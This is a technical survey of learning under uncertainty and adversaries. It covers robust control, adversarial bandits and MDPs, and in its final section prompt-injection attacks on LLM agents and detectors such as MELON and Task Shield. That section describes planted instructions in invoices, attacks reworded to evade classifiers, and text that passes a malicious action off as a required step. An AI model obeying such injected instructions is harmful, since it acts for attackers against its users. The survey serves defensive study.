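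Many natural shifts are not rectangular. Suppose a drone can earn £12 by carrying a part to a customer due east and flying back, and a headwind on either leg costs £10. On each leg, the wind blows from the east with the same unknown probability, between 30 and 70 per cent, and otherwise from the west. An east wind hinders the outward flight and a west wind hinders the return, so on average the drone meets one headwind per trip and the trip is worth £2, whatever the probability is.

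An agent that treated the set as rectangular would assume a 70 per cent chance of a headwind in both directions, so it would expect to lose £2 and would refuse the job. Refusing would be sensible if an opponent controlled the wind, but it is a mistake if the wind is natural. Engineers often assume rectangularity anyway, because the problem can be much harder to solve without it.

### Making the imagined opponent pay

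A robust agent also has to decide how large a set of possibilities to prepare for. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent approach this by charging the imagined opponent for every departure from the agent's own model. If the model is p and the agent's payoff is U, the opponent picks the distribution q that minimises

E_q[U] + θ KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the agent's average payoff under q. The second is the KL divergence of q from p, multiplied by a price θ. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, derive the opponent's best choice:

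q(x) ∝ p(x) × e^(−U(x)/θ)

This is the formula for the hostile bandit in Ortega and Legg's model, with β = −1/θ. Their bandit reacts to the agent's real strategy, whereas this opponent exists only in the agent's calculations.

For example, suppose the agent's model gives a delivery a 10 per cent chance of being late, which would cost £1,000. If θ is £1,000, the opponent raises that chance to 23 per cent, and the agent plans for that higher chance. A higher θ represents more confidence in the model, so if θ is £10,000, the opponent raises the chance only to 11 per cent.

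Dennis, Leitemo and Söderström (2006), in *Methods for Robust Control*, call the opponent a "fictitious evil agent" and describe it as a metaphor. Hansen and Sargent (2010) write of a "malevolent alter ego" and say that the apparent pessimism is a tool for making valuations robust. The QuantEcon lecture *Doubts or Variability?* shows that an investor who really believed the worst-case model would value risky investments the same way as one who used it only as a precaution, so an observer could not tell the two apart from their valuations alone.

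The owner still has to choose θ. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, suggest preparing for models that the agent's data cannot yet rule out. They use a likelihood-ratio test to decide whether the data came from the agent's model or the worst-case one. The detection error probability is the test's average chance of choosing the wrong model, so at 50 per cent the test does no better than guessing. The agent can safely dismiss the worst-case model when this probability is near zero, because the model's effects would already be obvious.

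If the two models differ only in the average of a normal distribution, the detection error probability is

Φ(−w√T/2)

Here w is the shift measured in standard deviations, T is the number of observations, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. In the steel example, the gap between the invoiced and measured weights has a standard deviation of 1 kg. For a shortfall of 0.2 kg and 100 deliveries, the formula gives Φ(−0.2 × 10/2) = Φ(−1), or about 16 per cent. The log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true model has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The statistician is therefore wrong when the ratio is negative, which means it is more than one standard deviation below its average.

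The error probability is about 40 per cent for a shortfall of 0.05 kg and 0.6 per cent for one of 0.5 kg. More data would narrow the range of shortfalls that the agent could plausibly fear. After 10,000 deliveries, the error probability would be 16 per cent for a shortfall of 0.02 kg, and a shortfall of 0.2 kg would be impossible to miss.

Like the earlier CUSUM figures, these overstate the detector's performance because they are based on knowing the exact size of the possible shortfall. They also weight the two kinds of mistake equally, although false alarms matter more when attacks are rare. An agent should therefore prepare for somewhat larger shifts than the formula gives.

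### Robustness for small shifts and detection for large ones

The detection error probability suggests handling small and large shortfalls differently. The manufacturer could order slightly more steel than it needs, to cover undetected shortfalls of up to 0.2 kg per delivery, and rely on a change detector to catch larger ones. It would not have to pay for constant protection against large shortfalls, because it could respond when one appeared. Anderson and colleagues apply this reasoning to shifts small enough for random shocks to hide. Their decision maker doesn't try to learn whether such a shift has happened, because enough data would arrive only in the distant future, to which the decision maker gives little weight.

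Franzmeyer and colleagues propose a similar division for attacks on an agent's sensors. A hardened policy, one made less sensitive to false readings, handles small changes. A detector looks for large changes and triggers a fallback when it finds one. They tested two ways of hardening a policy: randomised smoothing (the averaging method mentioned earlier) and adversarial training, in which the agent learns alongside an attacker.

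| | Change of up to 0.05 per observation | Change of up to 0.2 per observation |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement from smoothing | 61% | 15% |
| Average improvement from adversarial training | 10% | 8% |
| Established attacks detected, by task | 76–100% | 96–100% |
| Hidden attacks detected, by task | 0–1.5% | 0–4% |

The smoothing results fit the proposed division, because smoothing helped much less against large changes, and the detector caught almost all of those. Adversarial training helped little against changes of either size. The detector also caught most of the small established attacks, so a small change to the readings is not necessarily hard to detect.

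Neither defence covers the hidden attacks, which imitate normal operation. When these attacks could make the larger changes, they cut the agent's score on the pole-balancing task from 500 to 11, and the detector flagged fewer than 4 per cent of the attacked episodes. Smoothing limits the effect of only small changes to the numbers in a reading, and detection depends on how far the readings diverge from their normal distribution. An attack can get past both by changing the numbers a great deal while keeping that divergence low.

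The argument for leaving large shifts to a detector also depends on harmful shifts showing up in the agent's data. A large shortfall of steel will show up if the manufacturer's scale is accurate. In a hidden attack, the readings look normal while the pole falls, and making the policy more cautious about ordinary variation will not make the attack visible in the data.

### The cost of expecting the worst

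Critics of robust control object that planning for the worst case needlessly reduces performance when disturbances are mild. Wiener similarly criticised scientists who fight opponents that do not exist. In the paint shop, full correction performs 24 per cent worse than the gentle controller when the pushes are random.

Dennis and colleagues measured this loss in a simulated economy, where a central bank sets interest rates to stabilise inflation and output. They chose the size of the model errors the bank guarded against so that the detection error probability over 200 periods was 20 per cent. When the bank's original model was correct, the robust policy increased its losses by 49 per cent if the bank set policy after seeing each period's shocks, but by only 2.1 per cent if it had to decide before seeing them.

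The two fears were equally hard to rule out. A bank that had already seen the shocks worried only that its model had their averages wrong, while a bank that had not seen them also worried about errors in their variability, which did less harm in this economy. The detection error probability can therefore show that a fear is plausible, but not how much performance will be lost by acting on it. An owner should calculate that loss separately by simulating how the robust policy performs when the original model is correct.

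Defenders of robust control reply that the detection error probability at least rules out implausibly large fears. QuantEcon applies it to investors. US shares have paid so much more than safe bonds that standard models can explain the gap only if investors are extremely averse to risk. The gap could also arise because investors doubt their model of how consumption grows. But to explain the whole gap, the doubts would have to be so large that a statistician with 235 quarters of data would confuse the investors' model with the worst case only about 3 per cent of the time. This holds whether consumption follows a random walk or tends to return to a trend. Doubts with an error probability of 10 per cent are easier to defend, and could explain about two-thirds of the gap.

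An agent can also choose a moderate level of caution. In the paint shop, correcting 80 per cent of the error raises the cost under random pushes only 6 per cent above the gentle controller's, and lowers the worst-case cost from 3.62 to 2.56. The remaining possible reduction in worst-case cost is smaller and requires a larger increase in the cost under random pushes.

Another moderate option is to doubt the estimated probability of an opponent without assuming that one exists. Hansen and Sargent separate doubts about how much weight each model deserves from doubts about the models themselves. In the example of the two warehouses, a manufacturer that trusts its estimate should split its protection if the probability of an opponent is above 25 per cent. If it doubts the estimate, Hansen and Sargent's formula for the first kind of doubt, with θ at £3 million, lowers that threshold to about 17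 per cent.

None of these adjustments helps an agent discover that its assumptions are too pessimistic. Suppose the supplier answers 60 per cent of calls, so that phoning would cost £50 on average. The robust agent still pays £65 for a courier every time, and because it never phones, it never learns how often the supplier answers.

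## Learning well against chance and adversary alike

Unlike the robust agent that never phones its supplier, a learning agent has to try options that might turn out badly, and some will. Researchers in online learning study how much an agent must lose on these trials, and whether one method can keep losses low both when results come from chance and when an adversary picks them.

### Bandits and regret

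The simplest setting is the bandit problem, in which the agent chooses one arm in each round and sees only that arm's reward. Suppose the manufacturer's agent also sends spare parts to customers and picks courier A or courier B for each parcel. It scores 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 if it is late. It never finds out how the other courier would have done.

Regret is the gap between what the best single arm would have earned over all the rounds and what the agent earned:

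R = max over i of Σ g_i,t − Σ g_I(t),t

Here g_i,t is the reward of arm i in round t, and I(t) is the arm the agent chose. If A would have delivered 80 of 100 parcels on time, B would have delivered 70, and the agent's mixture delivered 76, the regret is 4. Low regret does not guarantee good results, because regret is zero when both couriers are always late.

When each courier has a fixed chance of being on time, the agent can use UCB1, which adds a bonus to each courier's average reward and picks the courier with the highest total. The bonus is larger for couriers the agent has tried less often, so it keeps checking a neglected courier, but more and more rarely. If two couriers' chances differ by Δ, the agent needs roughly ln(n)/Δ² trials of the worse one over n rounds. Each trial adds Δ late parcels on average, so the regret is about ln(n)/Δ. For a million parcels and a gap of 0.1, that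 is about 140 extra late parcels, ignoring constants.

UCB1 can fail completely against an adversary because its choices are predictable. Suppose a saboteur can delay any parcel and runs a copy of the algorithm to predict which courier the agent will pick next. The saboteur delays every parcel the agent sends and would let the other courier's through. All million parcels arrive late, although one of the couriers would have delivered at least half of them on time, so the regret is at least 500,000. The saboteur can work out the whole sequence of choices in advance, without watching the agent.

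Exp3 protects the agent against an adversary by choosing arms at random, with probabilities that depend on estimates of what each arm would have earned if the agent had always chosen it. To account for the rounds when the agent chose another arm, Exp3 divides each reward by the probability of the choice that earned it. A reward of 1 from an arm chosen with probability one tenth therefore counts as 10. With two arms, the regret over n rounds is at most about √(2n) whatever the rewards are, or about 1,400 for a million parcels, again ignoring constants.

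An agent that knew whether chance or an adversary determined its rewards could pick the right algorithm. If it wrongly assumed an adversary, it might lose ten times as many parcels as necessary, but if it wrongly assumed chance, it could lose half a million.

### Assume chance until a check fails

Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, asked whether one algorithm could match UCB1 on random rewards and Exp3 on adversarial ones, apart from logarithmic factors. Their algorithm starts by assuming that the rewards are random and looks for evidence against this. The version for two arms has three phases:

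1. **Exploration.** The agent picks a courier by coin flip until one appears clearly better, say A after τ parcels.
2. **Exploitation.** The agent mostly uses A. It sends parcel number t by B with probability τ/(2t), so the trials of B become rarer. After every parcel, it checks whether the results still fit fixed chances.
3. **Adversarial phase.** If a check fails, the agent switches to a version of Exp3 and never switches back.

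One check requires that courier A still look better than courier B by roughly the margin the agent found in the exploration phase. If the margin has shrunk too much, B may now be the better choice. If it has grown too much, each trial of B loses more than the agent planned for.

The other check compares two estimates of the same courier's record. The first is the plain average over the parcels it carried. The second weights each result by the inverse of the probability that the agent would choose that courier, as Exp3 does, to estimate the courier's average over all the parcels, including those it didn't carry. The two estimates should agree if the courier's chances are fixed. If those chances have changed, the plain average gives too much weight to the period when the agent used that courier most.

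Suppose that exploration lasts for 1,000 parcels, with A on time for 70 per cent and B for 60 per cent. Then winter comes and both rates fall by 20 points. The margin stays at 10 points, so comparing the couriers reveals nothing wrong. But by parcel 10,000, B has carried about 500 parcels before the change and 1,150 after it, so its plain average is about 46 per cent. Its weighted estimate is about 42 per cent, because nine tenths of all parcels came after the change. Because the two figures differ, the check will fail with enough data.

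The algorithm will then treat the winter as an adversary. It checks only whether the chances are fixed, so it responds to natural and engineered shifts in the same way. This does little harm, since the guarantee for Exp3 covers any sequence of rewards, but the agent gives up the lower regret it could have had. The algorithm also cannot switch back when spring comes. A saboteur could trigger the switch on purpose to make the agent do worse.

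Bubeck and Slivkins describe their solution as a theoretical proof of concept, and its constants are too large to be practical here. In the two-arm version, exploration ends when the estimated averages differ by 288 × ln(n)/√t. For a million parcels, that threshold never falls below about 4, while the rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent would therefore choose between the arms by coin flip throughout, and if their averages differed by 0.1, it would lose about 50,000 parcels. It would need about four billion parcels before settling on A.

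### One algorithm that never decides

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, removed the need for a switch. Their algorithm uses one rule throughout and has the best possible growth rate of regret in both cases. It keeps an estimate L_i of how many parcels would have been late if the agent had always used courier i, weighted as in Exp3. In the basic version, it picks courier i for parcel t with probability

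p_i = t/(L_i − x)²

where x is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

If the two totals are equal, each courier has a 50 per cent chance. If B's total is higher by 0.1 per parcel, as a gap of 0.1 would produce on average, the chance of picking B is about 22 per cent at parcel 100, 0.8 per cent at parcel 10,000 and 0.01 per cent at parcel one million. This is close to 1/(Δ²t), the rate an algorithm for random rewards should aim for. Trying B more often would waste parcels, and trying it less often would leave too high a risk of having picked the wrong courier. These chances add up to about ln(n)/Δ² trials of B, as with UCB1.

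A saboteur who wants the agent to keep choosing badly has to keep the two couriers' totals close. But the agent then picks each courier with similar probability, so the saboteur cannot predict its next choice. The agent can follow the rule without knowing whether the totals are close because of sabotage or because the couriers are similar.

The proof also uses one argument for both cases. Let w_t be the probability of choosing the worse courier for parcel t. Leaving out smaller terms, Zimmert and Seldin show that regret is at most

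R ≤ Σ c√w_t/√t

for some constant c. Against an adversary, w_t could be anything up to 1, so the sum is at most about 2c√n. When the rewards are random, there is a second fact to use, because each choice of the worse courier costs exactly Δ on average:

R = Σ Δw_t

Regret therefore equals twice itself minus itself, and the first expression can replace the doubled part while the second replaces the part subtracted:

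R ≤ Σ (2c√w_t/√t − Δw_t)

The term in brackets is at most c²/(Δt) for any w_t. Since 1/t adds up to about ln(n) over n rounds, regret is at most about c² ln(n)/Δ. When the gap is fixed, frequent wrong choices would cause more regret than the first formula allows.

With constants included, the proven limits for a million parcels are about 750 for random rewards with a gap of 0.1 and about 5,700 for any rewards. In Zimmert and Seldin's experiments with random rewards near one half, the algorithm clearly beat UCB1 and Exp3 but did slightly worse than Thompson sampling, a popular method that picks each arm with its probability of being the best.

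The low limit also applies in the winter example, because the proof needs only a fixed gap between the couriers. Their individual chances may change at any time, even in response to the agent's past choices. UCB1 and Thompson sampling can fail here, because they may compare one courier's results from good weeks with the other's from bad weeks. In examples that Zimmert and Seldin designed to make them fail, the regret of both grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds.

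These guarantees concern average regret, so a single run may go much worse. Zimmert and Seldin cite a proof by Auer and Chiang that no algorithm can have both the best possible regret on random rewards and the best high-probability bound on its regret against an adversary. Zimmert and Seldin's proof assumes that one arm is strictly better than all the others, although their experiments suggest this isn't necessary.

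The idea has spread beyond this one algorithm. *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) gives a general method for converting algorithms built for adversaries into ones that also do well on random rewards. The method guesses which action is likely best and runs an algorithm that does especially well if the guess is right. If enough rounds have passed and the algorithm has chosen one other action more than half the time, the method restarts with that action as its new guess.

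### An adversary with a budget

Most saboteurs could not tamper with every parcel. Researchers use a corruption budget, C, to describe the cases between pure chance and an unrestricted adversary. For each round, they count the largest change the adversary made to any arm's reward, and these changes can add up to at most C. Making one parcel late uses up 1 unit of the budget.

Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm has regret of about U + √(UC), where U is the regret on purely random rewards. An earlier guarantee they cite grew in proportion to C times the number of arms. The table compares both guarantees for U = 140 and two couriers, ignoring constants.

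| Budget C | U + √(UC) | U + 2C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 140 |
| 100 | 260 | 340 |
| 1,000 | 510 | 2,140 |
| 10,000 | 1,320 | 20,140 |

The square root comes from a small change to the proof. Corruption weakens the second fact, so regret is at least Σ Δw_t minus about 2C. If the proof subtracts only a fraction λ of that fact, the limit becomes roughly U/λ + λC. The best choice of λ is √(U/C), which makes both parts equal to √(UC). The saboteur must therefore tamper with four times as many parcels to double the damage this causes. For very large budgets, the general limit of about 1,400 applies instead.

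Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda (2024), in *Adaptive Learning Rate for Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, prove a tighter limit for heavy corruption, with ln(Δn/C) replacing ln(n) in the part that depends on C. For a budget of 10,000, this lowers that part from about 1,200 to about 480.

The agent doesn't need to know C or what caused the corruption. A thousand wrong results from a broken barcode scanner count the same as a thousand from a saboteur. But the formula measures regret on the rewards after the tampering, which is appropriate if the saboteur really delays parcels. If the saboteur only falsifies the delivery records, the agent's real regret can be higher by up to 2C, because it may learn to prefer the courier that is actually slower.

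### When actions have later consequences

Each round of a bandit problem starts afresh, but many agents face a series of connected steps. A Markov decision process models such a series, and an episode is one run through it from start to finish, such as handling one order. Regret then compares the agent with the best fixed policy, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each state.

An adversary could change the losses, for example by setting the fees the agent pays at each step. Learning is still practical if the transition probabilities stay the same, because a given policy then has the same chance of reaching a given state in every episode. The agent can learn these chances once and reuse them whatever the fees are. Over T episodes, regret grows like √T against adversarial losses. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs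 with Unknown Transitions*, give a single algorithm that achieves this rate and also keeps regret to a power of ln(T) when the losses are random. It adjusts the probabilities of actions in each state separately. They also prove that an agent that starts without knowing the transitions must incur some regret to learn them, even if the losses never change.

The agent can learn from less information than this suggests. Ito, Jamieson and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, assume that it sees only the total loss of each episode. A manufacturer, for example, might know an order's total cost but not which step made it expensive. When the transitions are known, their algorithms still have regret of order ln(T) on random losses and √T on adversarial ones. The corruption formula U + √(UC) also still holds.

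Very large losses make learning harder. If most payments go through safely but a single fraud costs £50,000, one fraud may distort the agent's average loss for a long time. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies losses whose variance may be infinite. Its algorithm skips extreme losses when it updates its estimates, then adds a correction for the omission. With known transitions, regret over T episodes remains of order ln(T) when losses are random. Against an adversary it grows like T^(1/α), where α is between 1 and 2 and is lower for more extreme losses. Ignoring other factors, that is 1,000 for a million episodes when α is 2, and 10,000 when α is 1.5.

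### When the adversary controls what happens next

Learning becomes far harder if the adversary can also change the transitions from one episode to the next. In *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) explain why with an example that works like a combination lock. Each episode has H steps, with A possible actions at each step. One secret sequence of actions gives a slightly lower expected loss at the end, and all the others are equally bad.

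There are two states, and one of them means that every action so far has been correct. The adversary swaps their labels at random at every step of every episode, so the agent can't use the state it observes to find the correct actions one step at a time, as it could if the labels were fixed. It has to treat each complete sequence of actions as a separate bandit arm. With A actions and H steps, there are A^H sequences, and regret over K episodes is at least of order √(A^H × K). With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million sequences, and the agent needs about that many episodes before it can do much better than guessing.

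Random relabelling is enough to cause the difficulty in this example. The adversary doesn't study the agent or react to it, so a website that scrambled its page layout for no particular reason could have the same effect. The problem is hard because the agent sees only the results of its own actions. Schlisselberg and colleagues show that the exponential growth disappears if the agent can find out after each episode where every action would have led. Good records could therefore help a great deal, although the computation might still take too long.

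Some researchers avoid the problem by using a weaker standard. They compare the agent with what a policy could guarantee against any opponent, much as in a robust Markov decision process, instead of with the best policy in hindsight. Schlisselberg and colleagues still compare the agent with the best policy in hindsight, but they assume that the adversary controls the transitions only at a few fixed steps, which they write as Λ. The transition probabilities stay the same at every other step.

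Suppose the payment agent handles each order in 20 steps, with three actions available at each, and two consecutive steps happen on a website that someone else controls. If all the steps were vulnerable, the limit on regret would contain the factor √(3²⁰), which is about 59,000. With two vulnerable steps, the factor is √(3³), or about 5. The full formula also contains powers of the number of states and steps, but these no longer grow exponentially. This result compares the agent with policies that consider only the current state. If the comparison includes policies that remember the whole episode, the limit contains the number of states raised to a power that grows with Λ but not with H.

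The method separates what the agent can learn from what the adversary controls. Whether the website sends the agent to a confirmation page or an error page may change every time. The steps that usually follow an error page stay the same because they take place in the manufacturer's own systems. The agent therefore learns how likely it is to reach each later state given each possible outcome on the website, and treats the outcome as part of an adversarial loss.

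So far, the agent has known which steps are vulnerable. If it doesn't, it can prepare one copy of the algorithm for each possibility and let Exp3 choose among them. For two vulnerable steps out of 20, it would need up to 190 copies. Each copy learns only from the episodes in which Exp3 selects it, so the agent also has to pick a copy at random now and then, about 1 per cent of the time over a million episodes. This adds regret of order K^(2/3), which for a million episodes is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √K. Schlisselberg and colleagues doubt that K^(2/3) is the best possible rate.

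A corruption budget would describe the same website poorly. If the adversary can completely change one step in every episode, the total corruption grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and so does the bound on regret. The owner needs a threat model to choose between a budget, which suits an attacker who can interfere strongly but rarely, and the model with vulnerable steps, which suits one who is always present at a known weak point.

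### What regret leaves out

Regret compares the agent's choices with alternative choices, judging both by the rewards that actually occurred. This is fair if nobody would have reacted differently to the alternatives, but a reactive opponent might have. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) states that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against such an opponent.

Suppose a supplier charges £90 if the agent haggled over its previous order and £100 if it accepted the price. Haggling takes £2 of staff time and doesn't change the price of the current order. An agent that always accepts pays £100 each time. At those prices, haggling would have cost it £102 per order, so it has no regret. But an agent that always haggled would have paid £92 for each order after the first.

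Minimising regret even leads the agent to the wrong choice here. Whatever happened before, accepting is £2 cheaper on the current order, so each decision to haggle adds £2 to the regret. Any algorithm that keeps its regret low must therefore accept most of the time, and will pay about £8 too much per order. This can happen without a hostile supplier, since customers who tire of repeated advertisements also respond to what the agent did before.

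Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a different measure, policy regret, which allows for the reaction:

policy regret = Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

Here f_t is the loss in round t, which may depend on every action so far, and X_1 to X_t are the agent's actions. The second sum is what the agent would have lost if it had chosen y in every round and the opponent had reacted to that. Over 1,000 orders, the agent that always accepts has policy regret of about £8,000. The agent that always haggles has almost none, although its ordinary regret is £2,000. Low policy regret and low ordinary regret can therefore be incompatible.

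An opponent can also exploit the algorithm itself. Arora and colleagues describe one that runs a copy of Exp3 and sets each arm's loss to Exp3's probability of choosing that arm. This pushes Exp3 towards equal probabilities, so with two arms it keeps losing about 0.5 per round. If the agent stuck to one arm instead, its losses would lower the copy's probability of choosing that arm, and the loss per round would fall towards zero.

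No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every reactive opponent, because the opponent's later behavior may depend only on the agent's first action. A supplier might decide after the first order whether to treat the customer well, and never reconsider. The agent's later choices then make no difference, so its ordinary regret is zero, but if the first order was the wrong one, its policy regret grows with each order. The agent could not have learned which first order was right without placing it.

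The agent can do better if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues group the rounds into batches longer than m. The agent repeats one action throughout a batch, and the learning algorithm receives only the average loss. Suppose each batch has 100 orders. If the agent haggles after a batch of accepting, the first order costs £102 and the rest cost £92 each, an average of £92.10. If it accepts after a batch of haggling, the average is £99.90, so the algorithm's feedback now shows that haggling is cheaper.

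For a batched version of Exp3, policy regret over T rounds grows like (m + 1)T^(2/3), where m is the length of the opponent's memory in rounds. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. The agent doesn't need to know m to run the algorithm, but the guarantee fails if the opponent's memory is longer than a batch. Batches of 100 would not expose a patient adversary who behaves well for 1,000 rounds and then attacks.

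Policy regret, in its basic form, also compares the agent only with fixed actions, which may all be poor choices against an adversary. In Ortega and Legg's example of an adversarial bandit, always pulling the better arm earns 0.36 per round, while choosing an arm by coin flip earns 0.5. An agent that settled on the better arm would have no policy regret, even though flipping a coin would earn more. Its owner can correct this by adding the coin flip to the list of arms, so that the agent tests it in batches like any other action.

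## Detecting injected instructions in what an agent reads

The saboteurs in the courier examples could delay parcels or falsify records, but they could not give the agent new instructions. An agent built on a language model is also exposed to prompt injection, because its instructions and the material it works on both reach it as text.

### Orders and data in one stream

A language model receives its developer's rules, its user's request and the contents of any email or web page it reads as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text). The security researcher Ariel Fogel argues that no reliable mechanism enforces different levels of authority within that sequence (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026). *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a computer security rule that a region of memory may accept new data or hold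 code that the machine will run, but never both. Developers train models to rank a user's instructions above those in a document, but this only makes them less likely to obey the document's instructions.

The agent can't ignore every instruction it reads, because legitimate documents often contain them. A supplier writes "reply by Friday", and a software manual gives the command for installing the program. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list, where the list itself supplies the tasks, such as paying the electricity bill.

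Suppose two invoices each carry a note asking the payment agent to send confirmation of payment to an outside address. The first supplier added its note because it has just hired a freelance bookkeeper. A fraudster added the second, hoping to learn when the manufacturer pays and to copy the style of its confirmations. If the notes use the same words, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no detector that reads only the notes can tell them apart.

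*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) presents the same difficulty to agents that manage computer networks. In some test cases, a risky change has genuine approval in a separate record. In others, an attacker has only written in a ticket that a manager approved it.

Most tests of detectors use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent working with bank accounts, workplace chat, travel bookings and office files. It has 97 user tasks. In the attacked versions, some of the data the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wants.

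### Classifiers that look for suspicious wording

The simplest detector is a classifier, usually a small language model that labels text as safe or as an attack. It checks each email, web page or other tool output before the agent reads it. If the classifier's score passes a threshold, the system removes the text or stops the agent. Developers train the classifier on ordinary text and known attacks, so it learns to flag wording that resembles those attacks.

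Some classifiers rely too heavily on single words. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, looked for words that were much more common in attacks than in ordinary text, such as "ignore". They then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words, and checked the sentences by hand. They tested four open-source classifiers on this set, called NotInject, and each labelled more than 40 per cent of the sentences as attacks. One classifier also flagged the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?"

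To reduce false alarms, Li and Liu fed a classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so each one the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens and added them to the training data. The new classifier's average accuracy across ordinary text, attacks and NotInject was above 83 per cent.

Newer safety models do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for two of them, while the worst, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6 per cent of those with three. A low false-alarm rate is only useful together with a high detection rate, since a classifier that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score on NotInject.

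False alarms can be even more common in an agent's ordinary work. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, found that one classifier raised an alarm in 62 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack. Even a correct alarm can keep the agent from finishing its task, because removing a document also removes the information the agent needed from it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested a classifier called PIGuard with a small model, Qwen3-4B. PIGuard cut the average success rate of five standard attacks from 33 to 3 per cent, but it also cut the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed from 44 to 34 per cent.

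An attacker can get past a classifier by avoiding the wording it has learned. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that each request looked like part of an ordinary workflow, without changing the attacker's goal, the position of the text or the target tool. Their success rate rose from 15 to 33 per cent against PIGuard, and from 8 to 54 per cent against TSGuard.

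### Running the agent again without the user's request

MELON, the detector that Zhu and colleagues propose, ignores wording and tests whether the agent's actions depend on what the user asked for. It works in four steps:

1. The agent chooses its next action as usual, based on the user's request and everything it has read.
2. A second run of the same model receives only the material the agent has read, with a neutral request to summarise it and carry out any instructions it contains.
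3. MELON stores every tool call that the second run proposes.
4. If a call from the first run closely resembles a stored one, MELON stops the agent before the call takes effect.

Suppose the user asks the payment agent to list this week's invoices, and one of them contains an instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger. If the agent is about to obey that instruction, the second run will probably propose the same email, although it never saw the user's request. MELON stores the calls because the two runs may reach the attacker's task at different times. The first may list all the invoices before it proposes the email, while the second has no other task to finish first.

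On GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four standard attacks from 16 to 0.2 per cent. It also raised a false alarm in nine of the 97 tasks without an attack. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to a real risk, because nobody had checked the instructions. But a user who wants the agent to work through such a list still can't have it do so. MELON also roughly doubles the number of model calls.

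Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 73 per cent of them, the attacker aimed to change what the agent told the user, for example by making it recommend an expensive purchase. MELON doesn't detect these attacks because it compares only the tool calls from its two runs. In another 15 per cent, the agent used information it already had in the first run but tried to fetch it again in the second, so the calls did not match.

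Several neutral requests can vote. If n of them each give a similarity score between 0 and 1, and a harmless action has an expected score of μ, the chance that the average passes a threshold θ is at most

e^(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With 100 requests, an expected score of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the probability of a false alarm is at most e^(−8), or about 0.03 per cent. A similar limit applies to missed attacks. But the formula assumes that the scores are independent, and one cleverly written attack could make all the scores wrong at once.

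### Checking that each action serves the task

Jia and colleagues' detector, Task Shield, checks whether an instruction helps the user, not whether it is harmful. A language model first extracts the user's goals from the request. It then extracts every instruction from the documents the agent reads and from the agent's own plans, including its tool calls. It scores each instruction from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each of the user's goals. If an instruction's scores add up to zero, Task Shield warns the agent and reminds it of the goals. It also blocks any tool call that fails the check.

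With GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested from 48 to 2 per cent. The share of tasks the agent completed under that attack rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Task Shield can also allow the items in a genuine to-do list, since they contribute to the goal of completing the list.

But any total above zero passes, so an attacker can present the malicious action as a step that the user's task requires. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found such attacks against prompt sandwiching, a defence that repeats the user's request after each document. In one successful attack, the injected text said that the agent had to invite a new person to the company's chat system before it could continue. Repeating the request doesn't help if the agent believes that the attacker's action is part of the task.

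The attacker's text can also mislead the checking model if that model reads it. Shayoni and colleagues tested a second model that judged the agent's proposed action without seeing the ticket or log that prompted it. With three small models as agents, the share of attacks that led to an unsafe action fell from 82.5 to 10 per cent.

Neither MELON nor Task Shield would show whether the notice of new bank details is forged. If the user has asked the agent to pay the supplier, updating the account serves that task, so Task Shield would probably allow the change whether or not the notice was genuine. MELON's second run might try to carry out the request in both a genuine notice and a forged one, in which case MELON would stop both. These detectors can find an instruction that diverts the agent from its task, but the forger wants the agent to do its task with the wrong account number.

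### Reading the model's internal activations

A fourth kind of detector uses the language model's activations, the numbers that each layer of its network produces as it reads. Abdelnabi and colleagues record the activations after the model has read the user's request and again after it has also read the outside document. They subtract the first set from the second and give the result to a simple classifier trained to recognize the differences that occur when a document contains an instruction.

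The method achieved a ROC AUC above 0.99 on six models, meaning that a random document with an injected instruction had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a random clean one. It also worked on kinds of attack absent from its training data. Because it measures how the model reacts to the text, it could detect an instruction even if the model's reply concealed it.

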